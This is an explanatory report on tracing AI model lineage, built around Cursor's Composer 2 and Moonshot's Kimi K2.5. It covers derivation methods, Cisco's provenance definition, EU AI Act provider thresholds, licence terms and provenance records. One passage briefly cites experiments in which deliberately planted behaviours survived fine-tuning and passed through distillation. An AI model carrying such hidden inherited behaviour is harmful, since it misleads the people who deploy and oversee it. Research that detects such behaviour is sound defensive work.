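# Establishing which AI models derive from which base models and datasets

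## How models descend from other models, and who needs to know

The lineage of an AI model is the set of earlier models and datasets that went into making it. Most developers of large models start with one that someone else has trained, adapt it for their own purpose and release the result under a new name. They largely decide for themselves how much to disclose about its origin, so a regulator, auditor or researcher who needs to know the lineage may have to work it out from documents or from measurements on the models.

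Cursor, an American company legally named Anysphere, sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for programming. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor attributed the gains over its earlier models to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining is further training of an existing model, so the phrase implied a starting model, which Cursor did not name.

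A developer who posts on X as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, a program that sits between an application and the internet and can read the data passing between them. One outgoing request contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which lets anyone download it. The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, also reportedly matched Kimi's.

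Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), which said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor has since named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in the first paragraph of *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush).

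The discovery depended on a leaked name. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in Composer 1.5, the previous model, and thought the gap in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon closed it. If an engineer had given the model a neutral identifier, the same request would have revealed nothing about Kimi. An identifier is also weak evidence on its own, because someone types it in and it can go out of date. The link became certain when the two companies that held the records both acknowledged it. If a developer renames the files and denies everything, an investigator needs other methods, which depend on what physically carries over from one model to another.

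### Weights, checkpoints and tokenizers

A language model is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture sets how many layers the calculation has, how wide they are, and how they connect. The weights, which determine the output, start out random. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to process any one piece of text.

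If two teams train the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights, their models may behave alike, but the individual weights will not correspond. If one team instead starts from the other's finished weights, the weights do correspond, and usually still do after a good deal of further training.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and any of them can be the starting point for another model. The model a company releases is only one of these checkpoints, so a derivative may start from one the public never saw.

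The tokenizer is separate from the weights. It holds a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, called tokens, and turns each sentence into a list of token numbers. Different tokenizers split the same sentence differently. In a footnote to the launch post, Cursor adjusted its speed comparison because Anthropic's tokens are about 15% smaller than those of Composer and the GPT models. A derivative usually keeps its parent's tokenizer, since the first layer of the network has a row of weights for each token and a new vocabulary would make those rows meaningless. But a developer can also train a model from random weights with a published tokenizer, so a matching tokenizer is a reason to look further but does not show that one model was built from another's weights.

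### What each derivation step does to the weights

Write *W* for one table of weights in the parent model and *W′* for the same table in the derivative.

Fine-tuning trains the parent further on a fairly small set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The resulting weights are *W′* = *W* + *ΔW*, where *ΔW* is the accumulated change, typically small compared with *W*. Continued pretraining has the same form but uses a much larger body of general or specialist text, so *ΔW* is larger. Reinforcement learning also starts from *W*, but the developer scores the model's own attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

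Composer 2 went through all of these. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a mix dominated by code, mostly on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then a shorter phase that extended the length to 256,000, then brief fine-tuning on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning then updated all the weights. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model came from the Kimi base. That figure is relevant to how much credit Cursor deserves, but Composer 2 still descends from Kimi, because the other three quarters went into adjusting weights that started at Kimi's values.

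To make an adapter, the developer leaves *W* unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on is the product of two thin tables, so *W′* = *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. Developers often publish only the adapter file, which contains none of the parent's weights but can't be used without them.

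Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The simplest form replaces each weight *W* with *W′* = *s* × round(*W*/*s*), where *s* is the step size. With *s* = 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. A 4-bit format allows only 16 possible values within each group of weights that shares a step size. This removes fine detail but preserves the overall pattern of large and small weights.

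A developer prunes a model by deleting weights that seem to matter little, either by setting individual weights to zero or by removing whole rows or layers. The remaining weights keep their values unless the developer trains the model further. Removing layers changes the shape of the network, so anyone comparing it with the parent model must first match each remaining layer to its counterpart in the parent.

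Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models by arithmetic. In the simplest case, the merged weights are *W′* = *αW*₁ + (1 − *α*)*W*₂, with *α* between 0 and 1. The parents must have the same layout, and merging generally works well only when they share an ancestor, because otherwise the weights being averaged don't correspond to each other.

Developers chain these steps freely. A model on a public platform might be a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, each made by a different person.

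### Distillation and shared data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the developer can see the probability *p*(*t*) that the teacher gives to each possible next token *t*, they can train the student to match these probabilities by minimising the sum over all tokens of *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)), where *q*(*t*) is the student's own probability for *t*. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. If only the teacher's text is available, the developer uses it as ordinary training data. Either way, the student starts from its own initial weights, which may be random or come from a third model, and the developer does not copy any of the teacher's weights into it.

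To make Composer 2 run faster, the Cursor team added layers that predict several tokens ahead. They started these layers from scratch and trained them to reproduce the probabilities from the main model's output layer. The main network's weights therefore derive from Kimi's, while the added layers inherited no weights from Kimi but learned from a network that did.

Distillation also needs much less access than fine-tuning, because it requires only an account with the parent model's provider rather than the model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. If that is right, comparing the models' weights would not reveal the distillation.

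Two models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same dataset. They may share facts, phrasing and even mistakes, although neither descends from the other. This is the most troublesome of the innocent explanations for similar outputs, and an investigator has to rule it out before inferring distillation.

### A small lineage graph

A lineage graph has one point for each model and an arrow from parent to child for each derivation step. Here is an example with seven invented models. A company trains Base from random weights. One developer fine-tunes Base on medical text to make Med, and another fine-tunes it on programs to make Code. A hobbyist averages Med and Code into Merged, and someone quantizes Merged to make Packed. A start-up then trains Student from random weights on answers collected from Merged. A separate laboratory trains Other from random weights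 on the same dataset as Base.

The graph's six arrows run from Base to Med and Code, from Med and Code to Merged, and from Merged to Packed and Student. Other has no arrows. Each arrow represents weights passed from one model to another, except the arrow to Student, which represents outputs.

A link is a finding that one model derives from another, and it may span several arrows. For example, "Packed derives from Base" is a true link that spans three. The seven models form 21 pairs, and in nine of them one model descends from the other through weights alone. If distillation counts as derivation, the number rises to 13, because Merged, Med, Code and Base become ancestors of Student. Laws and licences differ on whether distillation counts, so the same evidence can establish a link under one rule but not under another.

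A false link is a claim that two models are related in a way they are not. An investigator would make one by concluding that Other came from Base, or Base from Other, because they answer alike. Another investigator might find that the weights of Med and Code correspond and conclude that Code is the parent of Med, when the two are siblings. Mistaking the child for the parent is also a false link.

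A missed link is a real derivation that an investigator fails to find. Someone who compared only weights would miss the link from Merged to Student. An investigator who traced Merged to Code and stopped there would miss Med and any defect Merged inherited from Med.

The same mistakes are possible with real graphs. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes Cursor as building Composer 2.5 by returning to Kimi K2.5's published weights and repeating the recipe it used for Composer 2. That would make Composer 2.5 a sibling of Composer 2, though its name might suggest a child.

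### Who needs the answer

One use is tracing an inherited flaw. If someone finds that a widely used base model writes insecure code under certain conditions, everyone who runs a derivative needs to know, including those who have never heard of the base model. The committees' chairmen wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", that tracing the derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months. The search starts from one known model and has to find an unknown number of descendants, and any it misses stay in use with the flaw.

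A licensor works in the other direction, tracing a suspect product back to its own model. Kimi K2.5 comes under a modified MIT licence. A user quoted the modification in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The modification requires a product that uses the software "or any derivative works thereof" to display the Kimi name prominently once it passes 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. VentureBeat thought Cursor may not at first have met the attribution requirement, while Moonshot described the use as authorised. The parties agreed that Composer 2 derived from Kimi K2.5, but this did not settle whether anyone had broken the licence.

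Legal duties can also depend on lineage. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies another's model heavily enough can become a provider itself. A regulator then has to know whose model it was and how the company changed it.

Some procurement rules already cover what a product was built with, as well as the product itself. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". To comply, an agency has to find out what each of its vendors built on. Townsend's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*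 (2026) covers research from the networking company Cisco, which found that country-of-origin labels can obscure a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherits. Private companies face a similar problem. Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Anysphere told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, and to do that it must know which of its models descend from them.

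Researchers who study the field as a whole want the entire graph, for instance to estimate how many products are built on a handful of base models. A few wrong links do little harm to this work, but a consistent bias does more, for example if a method finds fine-tuned models easily but hardly ever finds distilled ones.

### What the investigator can get at

Which methods are open to an investigator depends on access, and there are roughly three levels of it.

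An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them number by number. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, but VentureBeat, covering the launch of Composer 2, found no sign that Cursor offered Composer 2 outside its own product, so no outsider could have made the comparison.

An investigator who can only query a model sends it prompts and studies the responses. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives the investigator much more information. Others apply filters, add hidden instructions or choose among several models, so it can be unclear which model produced an answer.

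Access to the developer's records covers training logs, configuration files, intermediate checkpoints, data inventories and contracts. These can settle questions that no measurement of the finished model will, such as which dataset a team used or whether it had permission. They can also be incomplete or false, and outsiders seldom see them without legal powers or the developer's consent. The House committees sought this kind of access when they requested documents from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and they reviewed internal evaluation records.

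In practice, an investigator can have more than one level of access. Fynn began as an ordinary customer able to send queries, but obtained a fragment of Cursor's records because the software exposed it. Companies other than the developer may also hold relevant records. Cursor used Fireworks AI's platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model, so an investigator with the power to demand documents could have asked Fireworks AI as well as Cursor.

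## Deciding which relationship has to be shown

The American chip company NVIDIA publishes a family of models called Nemotron. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the documented ancestry of several dozen of them. For example, the parent of AceReason-Nemotron-7B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made that parent by training a Qwen model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on text from DeepSeek's own R1 model.

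Suppose a US agency has to decide whether the order against DeepSeek products applies to the NVIDIA model. DeepSeek published that model's parent, but the weights originally came from Alibaba's Qwen. R1 is an ancestor only if distillation counts as derivation. A comparison of weights would presumably show a match with Qwen and none with R1, but the agency would still not know which relationship the order covers.

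An investigator therefore has to choose the definition before running any test, because it determines whether to compare weights, study outputs or ask for records. Someone who chooses a definition after seeing the scores can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

### Cisco's definition

In 2026 Cisco published a definition meant for general use, the Model Provenance Constitution. Under it, two models are related if and only if a causal chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Any one of five conditions is enough:

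- **Direct descent:** the developer started training from another model's trained checkpoint.
- **Indirect descent:** the developer distilled the model from a teacher.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone quantized, pruned or merged the weights, or converted them to another file format.
- **Identity:** one file is a byte-for-byte copy of the other.
- **Transitivity:** any sequence of these steps leads from one model to the other.

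Cisco also lists nine mechanisms, which settle some cases that the conditions leave vague. For example, a developer who replaces the vocabulary but keeps the other weights has still made a derivative.

Derivation is transitive with no cut-off, so a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models descends from everything upstream, however little of a given ancestor remains. Chang and colleagues point out that a derivation either happened or did not, while measurable similarity varies by degree and may fade over several steps. A link can therefore be real under this definition even if no available test would detect it.

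Cisco's wording is less clear about siblings. In the invented graph of seven models, Med and Code are siblings, but a chain of derivation connects them through Base. Whoever licenses Med has no claim on Code. Naming the alleged parent and child is safer than reporting that two models "share provenance".

The Constitution also has eight exclusions for resemblances that Cisco does not accept as links. One is independent reproduction. For example, OpenLLaMA copies the design of Meta's Llama models, but it has no link to Llama 2 because its developers trained it from scratch. Different sizes in one family are also excluded. The 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 are not linked because Meta trained each separately. (If a developer makes the small model by pruning or distilling the large one, the conditions for a link do apply.) T5 and mT5 have similar names but no link,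 since Google trained them separately on different text.

A shared vocabulary doesn't count either. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which use the same tokenizer but share no weights. The remaining exclusions are separate runs with the same random seed, similar designs from different teams, dimensions that match by coincidence, and a shared training objective.

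Cisco's main reason for drawing the line so tightly is the cost of a looser one. If a similar architecture were enough, a licensor could pursue every model with that architecture, and a security team would chase flaws in products that never contained the flawed weights. Cisco also argues that reviewers will agree more often about a causal chain than about resemblance, and that a developer cannot break the chain by editing a model's description. This seems right for fine-tuning, quantization and merging. (In doubtful cases Cisco labels the pair unrelated.)

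Distillation fits the definition less well, because the student receives no weights from the teacher. Chang and colleagues explain that "formal" distillation creates a link under the Constitution, while training on synthetic data (text that another model wrote) currently does not. But distilling from a teacher's text is also training on synthetic data, and this is how DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data makes the boundary less clear and has promised revisions. Until then, an investigator who alleges distillation should state whether the teacher passed on probabilities or only text, and how much of the training data came from the teacher.

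### Independent starting weights

Researchers who test weights statistically need a narrower definition. They call two models independent if each began from its own random draw of starting weights, regardless of what happened afterwards, including the choice of training data.

Because the starting weights are random, a researcher can calculate a p-value, which is how often two independent models would resemble each other by chance as closely as the pair in question. The hypothesis that no causal chain connects the models does not by itself give such a probability.

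Both definitions treat a fine-tuned model as related to its base, but they disagree about distillation. A student that started from its own random weights is independent of its teacher under the statistical definition, however much it learned from the teacher's answers, but Cisco's definition counts it as a descendant. A weight test can therefore correctly find two models independent when one was distilled from the other. An investigator who reported that result as "not derived" would be wrong under the Constitution.

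They also disagree about seeds, in the opposite direction. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random values, so two teams that use the same code, architecture and seed start from identical weights. Cisco sees no link between the resulting models, because nobody had trained those weights yet. But the models are not statistically independent, so a test that flags them is working correctly.

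### Matching the fact to the policy question

Many policy questions are not about weights. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and VAIL (a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour), distinguish six kinds of fact about a model's supply chain. The table pairs each with a question it helps to answer.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model | Do sanctions apply to the publisher? |
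| Model-weight provenance | Base checkpoints, fine-tunes, formal distillation, merges, pruning | Could a flaw in an ancestor's weights have reached this model? |
| Data provenance | Sources and processing of training and evaluation data | Did a particular dataset go into the model? |
| Model-mediated training influence | Models that supplied synthetic data, labels, critiques or reward signals | Did the developer train on a rival's outputs? |
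| Operational control | Who hosts or updates the system, or keeps technical authority over it | Can a foreign company read the prompts or cut off the service? |
| Behavioural characteristics | Similarities that testers observe in use | Does this model behave like its suspected ancestor? |

VAIL's catalogue contains 46 Nemotron models, all published by NVIDIA, an American company, but their base weights have different origins. According to the documentation, 27 have Qwen base weights, 10 have NVIDIA's own and nine have Meta's Llama weights. A procurement rule that favours American suppliers can treat all 46 alike, because it concerns the company that supplies them.

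An agency enforcing a rule against inherited flaws would want to know about the 27 Qwen descendants, and also whether any of the other 19 models learned from Qwen's outputs, since NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate synthetic data. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted behaviours survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially constructed behaviours passed from teacher to student through distillation. Ancestry shows only how a flaw might have reached a model, so someone still has to test the model to find out whether it did.

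If the worry is that data will leak abroad, a model's ancestry hardly matters. An agency that runs a Qwen model on its own computers, with no update channel and no connection to Alibaba, sends Alibaba no data. A ban on Chinese publishers would block that harmless use but allow an American-branded service hosted somewhere the agency doesn't trust. If the worry is continuity of supply, the agency would look at which upstream models, datasets, infrastructure and licences it depends on, and whether it could replace them.

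### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

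Compute means the number of arithmetic operations. For many language models, the guidelines approximate it as *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. If a developer retrains the whole model, *P* stays the same, so a third of the compute means about a third as many tokens. One model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. A modifier would have to train it on another 1.1 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first.

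If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and is not in the systemic-risk category, a modifier who knows this can use 3 × 10²⁴ operations before crossing the threshold. That is about ninety times the 3.3 × 10²² or so available to a modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it.

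It also matters who does the training. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model, however much compute the training used. If another company did the same training on the same weights, it could become a new provider.

Compute is a crude measure of change. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes combining it with a structured check for new or increased risks. In one of its hypothetical cases, a model falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct because the fine-tuning data contained several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. Such fine-tuning could cause real harm while staying far below the one-third compute threshold.

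The guidelines are not binding law, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's web page about them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation, and it has warned that its approach may change. The fixed figures depend partly on the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵. In April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating that threshold, despite pressure from experts and governments, according to Bertuzzi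 (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

A separate rule applies to AI systems, the products built around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party whose changes make a system high-risk may become its provider. An investigator should check which of the two rules applies, because a company could become the provider of a system without changing the model's weights.

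### Composer 2 and the one-third threshold

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the answers can differ for a real model. Lee Robinson estimates that the base, Kimi K2.5, accounts for about a quarter of the total compute. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. The threshold is one third of the base's compute, so Cursor used about nine times the threshold.

Robinson's figure was rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its precision. If the base accounts for a share *s* of the total compute, later training uses (1 − *s*)/*s* times the base's compute, which exceeds one third whenever *s* is below three quarters. It is harder to decide which operations count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute to generate attempts for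 scoring, and it is debatable whether that compute qualifies. Cursor would still be above the threshold if more than a ninth of its later compute counted.

By this criterion, Cursor is the provider of a new general-purpose model, assuming it offers Composer 2 in the EU and a coding model is general enough to qualify. Composer 2 is still a derivative of Kimi K2.5 under Cisco's definition, and the two models are not statistically independent. These findings are compatible because the Commission's test is about who owes which duties.

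A model's ancestry also remains legally relevant after its modifier becomes a provider. Cursor's documentation duties would cover only its modification and the data it used, so a regulator would have to get the rest from Moonshot. If the base model has systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold inherits that classification and must notify the Commission. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it also includes the compute used to produce any weights the developer started from. Composer 2's total of 4*C* would pass the 10²⁵ limit if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, even though Kimi alone could be well under that limit.

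### What licences attach to derivatives

Licensors write their own definitions of a derivative, or leave them out. The Kimi K2.5 clause about displaying the Kimi name covers the software and "any derivative works thereof", but the MIT licence on which Moonshot based its text does not define derivative works. Moonshot presumably had fine-tuned copies of the weights in mind. It is much less certain that the phrase covers a student model trained on Kimi's answers. A court would have to look to copyright law, and it is not settled how far copyright protects model weights.

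Meta's Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to create, train or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". The nine Llama-based Nemotron models in Chang and colleagues' list all have names that begin this way. The Llama 2 licence, a year older, prohibited using the outputs to improve other large language models. Distillation could therefore breach the Llama 2 licence but comply with Llama 3.1's if the developer follows the naming rule, so an investigator needs to establish the parent model's version as well as its family.

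Licence terms can also affect which records exist, because the AI Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from drawing up technical documentation. Someone who modifies an exempt model may therefore have no official compute figure to start from. The Commission does not accept a licence as open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, and Llama 3.1 requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at its release to get separate permission from Meta. Kimi's clause only requires large users to display a name, which is closer to the attribution terms that the Commission allows.

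### Four pairs under each definition

The table covers cases where a different company made the second model in each pair and distributes it. For Kimi, it covers only products that exceed the user or revenue limit.

| Pair | Cisco's Constitution | Independent starting weights | EU one-third criterion | Llama 3.1 naming duty | Kimi K2.5 display duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tune | Related | Not independent | New provider only if tuning took more than a third of the base's compute | Applies | Applies |
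| Parent and merge | Related | Not independent | Unclear: averaging takes little compute, but the Commission counts the parents' training in the merged model's total | Applies | Probably applies |
| Teacher and distilled student, trained from random weights | Related if the distillation is "formal"; unrelated if the student only trained on synthetic data | Independent | Poor fit: the student is a separately trained model, and the teacher's training compute does not count towards its total | Applies, because the developer used outputs | Uncertain |
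| Original and independent reproduction | Unrelated | Independent | Does not arise: the developer has modified nobody's model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

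## What developers declare, and how much is missing

Once an investigator has decided which relationship to look for, the easiest evidence to get is the declared record, which is what developers and platforms have stated about a model's origin. Sometimes this record is enough to establish the origin, as Cursor's technical report now is for Composer 2. But a developer who prefers not to disclose the origin, as Cursor did at first, can usually leave the relevant field blank.

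### Where a developer can name a parent

Hugging Face, the dominant public site for sharing models, has a page for each model with a description and metadata. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a product. A digital signature links a set of files to whoever signed them, and a build attestation is a signed account of how a computer system produced those files. The EU has a documentation form for providers of general-purpose models.

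| Record | Who writes it | Where the parent goes | Where the training data goes | What an outsider can check from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | The uploader, sometimes with software that fills in part of it | `base_model` | `datasets` | Whether the names lead to real pages |
| SPDX 3 bill of materials | Whoever compiles it, usually the developer or a supplier | `descendantOf` | `trainedOn` | Whether the file follows the format |
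| CycloneDX bill of materials | Whoever compiles it, usually the developer or a supplier | `pedigree.ancestors` | `modelParameters.datasets` | Whether the file follows the format |
| OpenSSF model signature | Whoever holds the signing key | No field | No field | Who signed, and whether the files have changed |
| SLSA build attestation | The platform that ran the job | The list of build inputs, if the platform includes it | The same list | Which platform signed, and what it recorded |
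| EU documentation form | The model's provider | A field for model dependencies | A section on training data | Usually nothing, because the form is not public |

On Hugging Face, each model's page comes from a model card, a text file the uploader writes. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the metadata at the top of the card can name the model's parent. For a fine-tuned model, the line might read `base_model: examplelab/base`, and for a merge the uploader lists several parents. The site uses this entry to link the model to its parents and to let visitors search for a model's descendants. Unless the uploader states the relationship, the site infers whether the model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized copy or a fine-tune. None of these four categories covers distillation, so the uploader has no obvious place to name a teacher model. The documentation doesn't mention comparing the models'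 files to check the entry. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the field "Finetuned From Model" as optional.

Someone other than the developer may fill in the field. For example, nielsr, who works for Hugging Face, proposed adding a base model and other metadata to an existing model's page (*Add metadata and improve model card*). Such an entry may well be right, but it is second-hand, and a visitor would have to check the page's edit history to find out who supplied it.

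SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, describes products as elements joined by relationships. Its *RelationshipType* list includes `descendantOf` for a parent model and `trainedOn` for a dataset, but nothing specific to fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Developers can describe those steps in the free-text field *informationAboutTraining*, but software can't reliably turn that text into an arrow on a lineage graph.

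SPDX also makes naming a parent model optional. The conformance rules in *AI*, the part of the standard for AI software, don't require a parent or a dataset, so a developer can write a conforming record for a fine-tuned model without mentioning its base. The rules do require exactly one "declared" and one "concluded" licence for each AI package, to separate what whoever compiled the record found in the package from what they concluded about it. SPDX has no matching pair of entries for ancestry, although one would be useful in a dispute.

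The SPDX format is still changing. Suriyawongkul, Bennet and colleagues (2025) recount how a community project extended SPDX's 2021 international standard to cover AI. ISO/IEC's *SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026) is the draft of the standard that will succeed the 2021 one. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 on 26 January, for testing only, and had not announced a final version by early September. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the AI and dataset profiles and an increase from 59 to 76 relationship types.

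CycloneDX is a formal standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Ecma International published its second edition as *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). In March 2026 the project published CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which recommends identifying a model on Hugging Face by the hash of one exact version. The hash changes when the owner replaces the model's files, even if the name stays the same. But the worked example of a derived model in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* identifies the parent as "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0, with no hash, and gives the version of the training data as "SNAPSHOT". An investigator would have to follow the links to other documents to find out which files these were.

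OWASP also offers a tool that generates a CycloneDX record from a model's Hugging Face page. This saves work, but because the record is drawn from the page, an investigator who finds the same parent model in both has only one piece of evidence. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that gathers metadata from several sources and flags conflicts between them, for example over licences. Comparing sources this way is more informative, provided they didn't copy from each other.

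CycloneDX may soon handle disputed claims better. Version 2.0 is announced for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Each finding in a record is meant to include the method behind it, the location of the evidence, a confidence level and the name of whoever asserts it. A record could then show a developer's account of a model's parent beside an auditor's different one, though someone would still have to do the audit.

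The EU form is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025. On it, the provider names any general-purpose models that it modified or fine-tuned and describes where the training data came from. Providers who sign the code give the form to the Commission's AI Office on request. They don't have to publish it, although a separate summary of the training data must be public. A regulator may therefore see the name of a parent model that researchers can't, but the name is still self-reported.

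### A record for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the developer of Med, the medical model in the invented lineage graph, writes a CycloneDX record for it. Without the optional parts, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "med",
      "publisher": "Example Health Software",
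      "name": "Med",
      "version": "1.0",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Base",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/examplelab/base@3b7e0c52d91f4a6880be17c3f5a29d046e8b1f73"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "medical-text" }]
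        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "medical-text",
      "name": "Medical Text",
      "version": "2026-03"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `ancestors` entry names the parent, and the long string after the @ sign identifies one exact version of it. The `datasets` entry points to the description of the medical text at the end. This is a good record because an investigator can learn from it which two sets of weights to compare.

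The developer then signs the release with tools from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation. According to the description of the software package *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program computes a digest of every file, a short string that in practice changes whenever the file does. It signs the list of file names and digests with the developer's private key. Someone who downloads Med checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list.

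Many developers use Sigstore, a public signing service, to sign their models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of the developer or the training system. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

If everything matches, OpenSSF (2025) describes the model as "untampered and authentic", where "authentic" means that the files came from the signer. The signed list contains *h*(*W′*), the digest of Med's weights *W′*, and also *h*(*R*), the digest of the record *R*, if the developer put the record in the same folder. The person checking needs *W′*, *R* and the public key, but does not need Base's weights, *W*.

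If the developer had started from Other, the unrelated model in the same graph, but written "Base" in the record, the signature would still be valid and every digest would still match. The check would fail only if someone corrected "Base" to "Other" after signing.

The signature does make the developer responsible for the claim, but only if the signed files included the record. If a test of the weights later shows that Med came from Other, the developer can't easily blame someone else for the entry. The signature format has a separate place for model-card information, but the package's developers have left its use for future work.

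### Build attestations, and whether they cover the parent

Signing protects users against someone swapping or altering a model on a public site (Google, 2023). Google acknowledged that signing leaves other questions open, and proposed applying SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) to models. SLSA is a framework for build attestations that treats fine-tuning as a build, with the base model as one of the inputs and the trained model as the output.

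At SLSA's higher levels, the platform that ran the job writes and signs the attestation. A hosting company's record that the training job loaded Base's files is better evidence than the developer's statement, because somebody else observed it. This advantage disappears if the developer owns the platform. The record also doesn't prove that the job trained from Base. The job could load Base and then start from weights that the training code fetched elsewhere, or that an earlier, unrecorded job had produced.

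Fine-tuning and quantization produce new files, and the child model's signature covers only those files, not the parent's. A careful developer verifies the parent's signature before training, but the child's signature doesn't show whether that happened. SLSA attestations don't extend to the parent either, so a platform can correctly attest to how it made Med even if nobody has checked how its parent, Base, was made.

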